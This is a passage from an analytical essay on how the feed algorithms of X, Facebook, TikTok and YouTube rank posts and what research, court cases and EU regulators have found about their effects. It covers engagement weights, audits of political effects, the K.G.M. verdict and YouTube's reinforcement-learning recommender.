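where each *w* is a weight. Actions such as likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Further code lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The software then sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones, after a last check for deleted posts, spam and violence.

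X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from this system. A hand-engineered feature is an input that staff design, such as a count of an author's replies in the past hour. The model now learns what to look for in a user's history. But people still choose the weights, the filters, and the adjustments for repeated authors and for accounts the user doesn't follow, which together make up the feed's decision rule.

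X also writes that the transformer "does all the heavy lifting by understanding your engagement history", which it describes as what the user liked, replied to, shared and so on. This is a claim about prediction, because the model takes that history as input and has learned which actions tend to follow.

Suppose a commuter has replied to ten posts about a rail strike. She may have been thanking people for travel news or swearing at them. If both kinds of commuter are equally likely to reply to an eleventh post, the model can predict that reply correctly without telling them apart. Telling them apart could still improve its other predictions, because the angry commuter may be more likely to mute someone, and muting is one of the 15 actions. The model could therefore learn something about displeasure, as far as it shows in recorded behaviour. X does not claim in its description that the model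 understands why people engage.

The May update also added Grox, a service for what X calls "content understanding", which sorts posts into categories and detects spam and policy violations. These tasks concern what a post contains, which is different from what a reader gets out of it.

### What the weights decide

X published the formula in January without the values of its weights, and they were still missing in May. Researchers told Engadget that the release was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). On 13 August X published far more code. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that this release includes the parameters that weigh the different signals. X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its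 rules, saying that spammers could use the information to evade them.

Twitter had published an earlier set of weights in 2023. In the first version, a like was worth half a repost and a reply was worth 27 reposts, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* Twitter soon replaced these figures. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, lists the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply.

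A simplified example that counts only likes and replies shows how the weights affect ranking. Post A is a photograph of a sunrise, which a certain user will like with probability 0.10 and reply to with probability 0.005. Post B is a provocative claim about a football referee, which she will like with probability 0.03 and reply to with probability 0.03. With the revised 2023 weights, A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.1175, and B scores 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.42. Post B therefore ranks higher, although she is more than three times as likely to like post A.

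| Weight of a reply (a like stays at 0.5) | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (first version, 2023) | 0.185 | 0.825 | B |
| 13.5 (revised version, 2023) | 0.1175 | 0.42 | B |
| 5 (August 2026) | 0.075 | 0.165 | B |
| 1 (hypothetical) | 0.055 | 0.045 | A |

The order flips when the reply weight drops below 1.4. The predictor is the same in every row, so an engineer can change what the feed promotes by editing one number, without retraining the model.

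The August figures come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), where the marketing agency Foreground Digital copied them from X's code. The highest positive weight, 20, goes to copying a post's link and to a reply between people who follow each other. Quotes, private shares and other replies have 5. The negative weights are much larger, at −234 for a report, −58.8 for a mute and −43.2 for "not interested". If the user had even a 0.04% chance of reporting the referee post and no chance of reporting the sunrise, the sunrise would come first. So the current formula does not reward every reaction. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, made a similar point about the 2023 weights and welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their own feeds.

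The weights are also harder to interpret than they look because they reflect both how much X values an action and how often it occurs, according to a comment in the code that Foreground Digital describes. Few people copy links. If one viewer in 5,000 does so, a weight of 20 adds only 0.004 to a post's score, while a 3% chance of a like, with a weight of 0.5, adds 0.015. The weights therefore don't mean that X values a copied link forty times as much as a like. The published numbers define the objective exactly, but outsiders still have to ask the company about the purpose behind them.

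### What users do and what they say they want

X says its system finds content relevant to the user. The formula counts users' actions, so it treats behaviour as evidence of what people want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and preferences people report when asked "stated". If the two agree, engagement is a good proxy for relevance.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for users with a chronological feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them, behind an overlay that kept them from reading the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent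 tweets from accounts the participant followed. They then showed each participant both sets in random order and asked what emotions the author of each tweet expressed, how the tweet made the participant feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets they also asked about hostility towards the other side.

The chronological tweets came from accounts that each participant had chosen to follow, so the comparison separates the algorithm's effect from the participant's choice of accounts. Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers vary. Tweets that the algorithm picked expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and made readers angrier by 0.27. Among political tweets, the gaps were 0.75 and 0.37. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more animosity towards the reader's political opponents,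 by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

Readers felt angrier, and also somewhat sadder, more anxious and happier. The researchers had expected less anger and more happiness, because they thought a platform that tests its algorithms for whether people come back would favour pleasant feelings.

Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. So the proxy worked a little better than no ranking overall but failed for political tweets. Milli and colleagues note that, in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so an operator that looked only at time spent would have missed the problem with political tweets.

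Ranking X's feed simply by what people say they want could have drawbacks. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting each participant's roughly twenty tweets by their own ratings. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and tweets hostile to the other side remained about as common as before. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without animosity greatly reduced the hostility without making the selection more one-sided. The simulations used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by X's algorithm, so a platform choosing from millions might get a different result.

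The audit has other limits. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. Stated preferences can also be unreliable, because someone may say she doesn't want political quarrels but enjoy them. Still, a wish to look high-minded doesn't easily explain why participants gave lower ratings to the political tweets the algorithm chose, since they rated political tweets in the chronological feed higher.

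A later comparison points the same way. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and co-authors surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, such as humility or hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds against the answers. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news report on the work, states that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. This is a different measure from the slight overall preference in Milli's audit, since a person who prizes humility may still want to see a boastful boxer's posts. Asking about individual posts seems a more direct way to check whether a feed gives people what they want, while asking about values is a better guide to what they would approve of on reflection.

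### Seven weeks on the feed

Milli and colleagues recorded reactions to single tweets, which may fade within the hour. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, looked for lasting effects. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random. The analysis covers the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, the default, and the rest had switched to the chronological feed themselves, so the researchers could measure the effects both of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

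Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed were using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Turning the algorithm off lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

Turning on the algorithmic feed also moved political opinions to the right. People who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. With so many questions, some differences would appear by chance, so the researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current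 events into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect is modest and its size is quite uncertain, partly because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed.

Participants' attachment to their party did not change, and their feelings towards the two parties grew no further apart. This is consistent with the hostility that Milli and colleagues found, since a tweet can briefly make someone think worse of her opponents without changing her general view of them. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty may be too rigid to shift in seven weeks, while opinions on current events move more easily.

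Turning the algorithm off changed none of the political measures. About 3,760 people were in this half of the experiment, so a small sample can't explain the result. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 also found that removing the algorithm had no effect on political attitudes.

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them posts from accounts they didn't follow, and some of them began to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use therefore still follows accounts it helped them find. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not.

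This explanation is plausible, and the data on follows support it, but there is another. People who had turned the algorithm off before the study had rejected the default, and they may react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education, how people used X and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for unrecorded traits such as a desire for control. If the first explanation is right, experiments that only switch an algorithm off will understate its effects. Milli's audit would also be affected, because some of the accounts in the chronological comparison would be there as a result of earlier recommendations.

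Both teams studied X's 2023 system, which the company has since replaced. When X released its new code, Social Media Today reported Musk's statement that the feed had been "purely AI" since November. The weight on replies has also changed. The two experiments are evidence about what ranking by predicted engagement can do, but they don't measure the effects of today's feed.

### Whether anyone chose the political shift

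Someone at the company may have specified the shift in opinions, by writing a political preference into the code or choosing weights to produce one. The shift may instead have been a by-product of a formula that had nothing to do with politics, or the evidence may be too thin to tell.

The formula that X published in 2026 contains 15 kinds of action and no term for a post's politics. This is some evidence that the company did not specify a political effect, but the formula describes a later system. The 2023 release lacked key parameters, and a political preference could also be built into a filter or an adjustment for particular accounts. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that critics have accused Musk of increasing his own reach and that of accounts with views close to his. Neither experiment tested these accusations.

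The contents of the feeds fit the by-product explanation better. Gauthier and colleagues captured the first 100 posts that participants would see under each setting. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. The share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%, and the share from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. Liberal activists' share rose from 12.9% to 16.1%, and conservative activists' share rose from 8.4% to 11.0%. An algorithm that favours posts that draw a response would produce much of this pattern without any information about politics. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform.

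Yet conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. Conservative posts of all kinds rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed, while liberal posts rose from 32.0% to 33.0%. Conservative posts may have drawn more replies from the people who saw them, but a deliberate boost could also have produced these figures. Researchers could test for a boost by comparing conservative and liberal posts that had the same predicted engagement for the same user. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, something other than engagement must have lifted them. Neither research team could make this comparison because they didn't have access to the predictions.

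The by-product reading is therefore more likely, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Even if the company had deliberately boosted conservative posts, that alone wouldn't mean it had specified the change in opinion, because the change also depended on the readers. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, although the algorithm also raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw.

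### The four questions

X's staff set the goal by choosing which actions count and by how much. The model learns its probabilities from users' behaviour, and users can improve their own feeds by marking posts "not interested", but they do not decide how much a reply counts. This describes only what the formula contains, and nobody has shown that the company set the political result as a goal.

The system's outputs affect its later choices even without retraining. When a user replies to a post the feed showed her, the reply joins the history that the model uses the next time she opens the app. A new follow changes which posts are candidates for her feed. The August 2026 weights give a predicted follow 4 points, eight times as much as a like, so the current formula favours the behaviour that, according to Gauthier, makes the feed's influence last. But the formula scores one post at a time and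 adds nothing for what the user will do on later visits.

The ranking software alone adapts to changes in its users' behaviour and to little else. If a user loses interest in football, her recent history will show it, and the model can lower its predictions for football posts even if it is never trained again. But if a redesign of the app hid the first post behind a banner, the software would still put the highest-scoring post there, because the score doesn't account for the effect of a post's position in the feed. And if replies began to drive people off the platform, reply-heavy posts would keep their high scores until an engineer lowered the weight on replies. Milli and colleagues point out that platforms do run experiments to find out which version of an algorithm keeps people coming back, so the company and its software together pass the causal test for that goal.

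The model represents what predicts an action, but no one has shown that it represents what the goal is about, which is relevance or value to the user. The low ratings for political tweets don't settle this, because a high weight on replies can send angry posts to the top regardless of what the model understands. A better test would use pairs of users with similar histories, one of whom tends to reply in anger and the other in thanks, and check whether the model predicts that the angry one will mute more authors. Outside researchers could attempt a similar test. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that X gave some of them early access to the August code and that they trained and ran the scoring system themselves.

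## Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and who answers for a feed's goal

X's code shows what its feed rewards, but not why staff chose those weights or what they noticed afterwards. Part of that history is public for Facebook because Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company (now called Meta, which also owns Instagram), disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021. Many of them concern a change Facebook made to its feed in 2018. Since her disclosures, a Los Angeles jury has held Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their products, and the European Commission has accused TikTok of breaking EU law with the design of its feed.

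### Points for comments and points for anger

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He argued that contact with friends and family does people good, while passively watching videos may not. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

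Facebook staff turned this purpose into a points system, which Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, a Wall Street Journal investigation that drew on Haugen's documents. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, or a reshare with no added text, earned five, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers. As on X, a model predicted the interactions, and the points weighted its predictions.

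Long comments are a reasonable proxy for meaningful contact between two sisters, but people also write them when they quarrel. Suppose a woman's post about her new job gets 60 likes, while a rumour that the council plans to ban wood stoves gets 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 long comments. At 1 point per like, 5 per angry reaction and 30 per long comment, and leaving the multipliers aside, the job post scores 60 and the rumour scores 10 + 100 + 300 = 410.

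The documents show a second motive. The company was worried that people had been commenting and posting less during 2017, and a score built on comments seemed likely to reverse the decline. Conversations between friends serve both purposes, while quarrels between strangers serve only the second.

Facebook's own researchers reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that European political parties felt the new ranking pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. This is the party's own estimate, and parties have other reasons to attack each other. But a feed can become angrier this way without any change in the model, because the people who write the posts adapt to the formula.

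Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering at Facebook, told the newspaper that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to track down and limit such abuse. A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation of the same documents, traces how Facebook weighted the angry reaction. In 2017, when Facebook began to count an emoji reaction as five likes, an employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. The company reduced the weight on anger to four likes in 2018. By 2019 its data scientists had found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Staff proposed a much deeper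 cut that year, but the company did not adopt it. In 2020 it cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it set anger to zero and raised love and sadness to two. Data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active on Facebook as before. The weight on anger had apparently gained the company nothing, though managers may have feared that cutting it would reduce activity.

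Another dispute concerned the algorithm's boost for posts that were likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Early tests showed that removing the boost for health and civic topics reduced the spread of false content. After a meeting in April 2020, an employee recorded that Zuckerberg would not extend the change to other topics if it materially reduced "MSI", the company's abbreviation for meaningful social interactions. Here MSI meant the points total, a proxy for those interactions. Using the same name for both probably made it harder to argue that the total was rising at the expense of the interactions themselves.

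### What changed when Meta switched the ranking off

The leaked documents contain many warnings but little about whether the ranking changed users' opinions. Researchers from Meta and several universities tested this around the 2020 presidential election. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) report the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. For three months from late September, the researchers showed a randomly chosen group the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking.

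The chronological feed cut the time people spent on Facebook by about a fifth and on Instagram by about a tenth, and people also liked and commented less. Participants were heavy users to begin with. On Facebook, those who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those who were switched to the chronological feed spent 37% more.

On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less uncivil content but more political content, and over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. So Facebook's ranking in late 2020 showed people more incivility but less from untrustworthy sources, presumably because Meta had added rules to demote those sources. Switching to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on how far apart people were on political issues, how they felt about the other party or how much they knew about politics. In a companion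 experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about current events, but their opinions did not detectably change.

With so many participants, a large effect on individuals over three months would very probably have shown up. But the results don't show what the 2018 formula did, because the experiment began in the same month that Facebook stopped counting anger reactions. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out in *Science* that Meta took emergency measures around the election that reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the usual feed, so the comparison group saw less of it than the algorithm would normally have shown. Everyone outside the study kept the algorithm, so publishers and politicians went on writing for it. If the ranking caused harm by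 changing what a Polish party chose to post, participants with chronological feeds would have read those posts too.

The fall in use means that Meta had a commercial reason to keep ranking by predicted engagement, regardless of how the ranking affected politics.

### What the Los Angeles jury decided

A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., sued Meta and YouTube, claiming that their feeds had harmed her as a child who couldn't stop using them. The experiment was not designed to test for this kind of harm. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, she said that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that addictive use contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, were also defendants but settled before the trial.

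Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that lawyers for the plaintiff, K.G.M., therefore focused on design features such as autoplaying videos and "infinite scroll", which keeps adding posts to the feed. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction*, report that Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the case go to trial because K.G.M. had evidence that such features harmed her independently of any content. Her order still allowed Meta to argue to the jury that the content K.G.M. viewed had caused her injuries (Superior Court of California, 2025).

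At the trial, the companies denied that social media had caused K.G.M.'s problems. They pointed to her family history, difficulties at home and at school, and learning disabilities, and argued that she had used their platforms to cope. Meta said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause, but one former therapist testified that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood".

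On 25 March 2026 the jury found for K.G.M. The jurors answered yes to all seven questions on the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and gave the same answers on its *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). They found that each company was negligent in the "design or operation" of its platform, and that each knew, or should have known, that its platform was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise it. They also found that neither company had warned users adequately, though a reasonable company would have given a warning. For each company, they found that both the negligence and the failure to warn were substantial factors in harming K.G.M.

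The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. It added $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The jurors were not unanimous, CBS News reported. On the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, they found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". They did not have to say which of the three applied, and in California malice can mean a conscious disregard for other people's safety, so the finding doesn't establish that either company meant to hurt her.

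The forms contain no question about algorithms or about any particular feature, such as infinite scroll or autoplay. Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, quotes the judge's instruction that the jury could not hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to the plaintiff. The jury therefore did not decide whether the companies were negligent in using algorithms to choose posts and videos.

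Calvert, a critic of the verdict, writes that the jury found that the content was not what harmed K.G.M. The verdict forms contain no such finding. They record that design or operation was "a substantial factor", which leaves room for other factors. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that Kuhl later wrote that there was substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design features "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". She was ruling on whether the evidence could support the verdict, not on how much the content contributed.

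Calvert also cites the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who observes that all media try to keep people coming back and that novels and television series use cliffhangers to do this. One could reply that a novel gives every reader the same cliffhanger, while a feed is tailored to each user. But that reply depends on personalised recommendation, which the jury had to disregard.

Judge Kuhl denied both companies' motions for a new trial in June 2026. ABC News reported that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and that YouTube also planned to appeal. The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* predicts that the appeal will consider whether Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms. The verdict sets no precedent by itself, but Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* reports roughly 1,600 pending cases in California.

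### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms responsible for the harmful effects of their recommender systems, as Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen stressed in remarks reported in ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. The Commission opened proceedings in 2024 against TikTok, which has 170 million users in the EU according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026).

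On 6 February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a "highly personalised recommender system". In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spend on the app at night, and had offered screen-time tools that were too easy to dismiss. The Commission said TikTok needed to change the basic design of the service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them, according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design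 findings* (2026).

On 6 November the Commission turned to TikTok's recommender. Its summary, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

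*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists they had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One such video about what somebody eats in a day may do no harm, but hundreds in a row can harm a girl who already worries about her weight. A moderator who judged each video separately would remove none of them. In this account, the harm comes from the sequence of videos, which the recommender produces.

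The Commission also found TikTok's safeguards ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, the Commission's explanation is that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over users' stated wishes to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to give those wishes more weight and to stop using viewing time as a signal. Milli and colleagues measured the same gap between revealed and stated preferences on Twitter, but here a regulator is telling the operator which kind of evidence to use.

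EU law requires TikTok to offer a feed without personalisation, and only 0.2% of its users choose it, according to an official cited in Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). TikTok might take this as a sign that few users want anything else. But people tend to stay with a default, and the alternative removes all personalisation, so it doesn't help someone who wants a personalised feed with fewer videos about dieting.

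In Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok's spokesperson says the Commission made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted the platform's architecture, and that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. Martin reports that the investigators used internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, but outsiders can't yet settle the disagreement because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

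Both sets of findings are still preliminary. TikTok may now inspect the file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. As of the November announcement, it had not fined TikTok under this law.

### Whether a company can answer for what it could not predict

Facebook's history fits well with the view that a feed is a tool. An executive announced the purpose, and staff set the point values. Researchers reported the side effects, but the company kept the weight on the anger reaction for at least another year. After the company removed it, the feed changed in the direction the researchers had wanted, and there is no sign that the software acted to restore the old result.

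There is less evidence that TikTok's managers knew what their feed was doing and let it continue, and most of it is second-hand. The Commission says that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. Martin also cites a Bloomberg report about an internal review, which showed that TikTok had developed a change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld it from a control group of about 10% of its users. This means that staff knew about the problem and had built something to reduce it. It doesn't prove indifference, because companies use control groups to find out whether a change works.

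The main objection to calling these systems tools is that ordinary tools are predictable, while the people in charge of these systems didn't know what the systems would promote. The employee who warned Facebook in 2017 had only a suspicion. The Indian newspaper Mint reported that Ruofan Ding, an engineer who worked on TikTok's recommender from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that the algorithm was a "black box" and that his team relied on safety staff to remove harmful posts.

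But Ding also said that the algorithm was refined every week and that he had begun to see more "borderline" content, meaning posts that are harmful but legal. He could notice the trend without being able to explain any single recommendation. The Commission's officials likewise said that they did not need the exact algorithm for their tests. A company doesn't have to know why its model picked a video to count how many diet videos it shows a 14-year-old in an evening. So opacity can excuse a company for failing to foresee a result, but not for failing to look for it, and it is no excuse once the company's own researchers have reported it. (TikTok called the claims in the BBC's report "fabricated", and Meta denied deliberately amplifying harmful content for money.)

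Opacity matters more when a company tries to repair a feed. If the Commission is right about the "not interested" button, the remedy is to change a priority that people set. Repair would be harder if TikTok stopped counting viewing time and the rabbit holes remained because the model inferred the same interest from likes, comments and searches. Facebook's formula had a similar weakness. With anger reactions worth zero points and the other 2018 values unchanged, the rumour about wood stoves still scores 310, against 60 for the post about the new job, because of its long comments. Staff do control such a system, but by trial and error.

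The legal cases can't establish whether a company's software is a tool or an agent. The jury considered what a reasonable platform designer or operator would have done, and the Commission is considering whether TikTok assessed and reduced its risks. A company could be responsible on those grounds even if its software were an agent. The records are much better evidence about responsibility, and they support holding a company to account for choosing its objective and for keeping it after staff reported the effects.

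### The four questions

Facebook's managers set the goal of its feed, and the documents show them revising it. TikTok also sets its own feed's goal, though the weights are not public. The European Commission has proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. If it passes, legislators would set part of the goal for both companies in Europe.

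As on X, the system's outputs affect its later inputs through each user's recorded behaviour. On Facebook, the outputs also affected later inputs through the people who post, since a party that wrote angrier posts to suit the ranking changed which posts were available to rank.

The feeds also adapt to what a user watches or clicks, but the public record doesn't establish that the software would respond if its longer-term effects changed. At Facebook, staff rather than the software noticed that posts drawing angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, and staff changed the weight those reactions carried in the ranking. The company and its software together passed the causal test in that case, though slowly.

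It is unknown whether either system represents what its goal is about. Viewing time doesn't record why a user watched a video, just as a reply on X doesn't record why she replied, though a model might infer the reason from the rest of her behaviour. TikTok could test this by asking a sample of users, a week after viewing, which videos they wished they had not seen, and checking whether the model's internal representation of each user predicts the answers better than viewing time does.

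## YouTube's reward-trained recommender and whether it learns to change its users

X's formula scores one post at a time and does not count what the user does on later visits. Google has trained part of YouTube's recommender by reinforcement learning, so that a video's reward includes what the user watches in the hours after it. Such a system could raise its reward by finding better videos, or by changing its users until they are easier to please. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that social media algorithms do change their users in this way. Researchers have reproduced the effect in simulations, but most studies of YouTube itself do not measure it.

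### How the recommender learns

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Google, describes the system, which is one of many programs that nominate videos. A separate ranking model scores the nominations before users see them on the home page or beside the video they are watching, so the reinforcement learner only partly determines what users see.

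The learner's state is a list of numbers summarising a user's history. A neural network updates this list after each video the user responds to. The learner then picks a video from a catalogue of millions. The reward reflects "different user activities", such as clicks and watch time, and is zero for a video that the user ignores. Each recommendation gets credit for the rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours.

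The training algorithm, REINFORCE, goes through recorded recommendations and raises the probability of each one in proportion to its credit. If watch time were the only reward, a cookery video that led to two hours of viewing would get twelve times as much credit as a news clip that led to ten minutes.

REINFORCE assumes that the policy in training made the recommendations itself. At YouTube, most of the records come from older versions and from other recommenders. Suppose these showed video A to a certain kind of user 20% of the time and video B 1% of the time, and that both lead to half an hour of viewing. Video A then appears in the records twenty times as often and gets twenty times the reinforcement, only because the old recommenders favoured it. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each record by

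*π*(*a* | *s*) / *β*(*a* | *s*),

where *π* is the probability that the new policy recommends video *a* in state *s*, and *β* is the probability that the old recommenders did. If the new policy gives both videos 5%, each record of A counts 0.25 times and each record of B counts 5 times, which cancels the old preference. Google could not log *β* for every recommender, so the network estimates it from the records. The researchers also cap the weight at about 20, because otherwise a rarely shown video that did well by luck could dominate the training.

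"Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System" tests its correction in a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the learner trains on data from an old system that favoured the worst items. The corrected learner settled on the best item, which an uncorrected learner would end up choosing only 4.5% of the time by the paper's formula.

YouTube shows a page of videos, but a policy that puts all its probability on one video gives no basis for choosing the others. A second correction therefore multiplies each update by *K*(1 − *π*)^(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of videos the system draws and *π* is the probability that the policy picks the video in question. With *K* at 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video the policy hardly ever picks, 3.3 for one it picks 10% of the time, and less than 0.1 at 30%. Once a video is likely to appear on the page, training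 stops promoting it, and other videos can gain probability.

### What the live tests measured

The system also needs data on videos it would not normally recommend. Showing videos completely at random would produce some inappropriate recommendations, so YouTube keeps the most probable videos and fills the remaining places by sampling from a larger set of fairly probable ones. Chen and colleagues tested this sampling method and the two corrections on real users.

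| Change | Time spent watching | Number of videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| Training on data from sampled recommendations | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Correcting for the old recommenders' choices | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Correcting for showing several videos at once | +0.85% | −0.16% |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the percentages can't be added together to get a total gain, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. The first correction also nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the videos the old system favoured.

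Chen and colleagues say the recommender's purpose is users' long-term satisfaction. In one test, people watched more videos for about the same total time, and the researchers took this as a sign that they were enjoying themselves more. In the next test, people watched slightly fewer videos for longer, and the researchers counted this as an improvement too. Either interpretation may be right, but the paper reports no user survey that could confirm it.

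Google researchers have since published more about this approach. *Δ-OPE* (2024) cites two later papers led by Minmin Chen. Judging by their titles, one covers models of how users respond (2021) and the other an "actor-critic" recommender (2022), which also learns to estimate future reward. The 2018 paper describes one component as it was then, and YouTube may have changed it considerably since.

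### Russell's claim and what it requires

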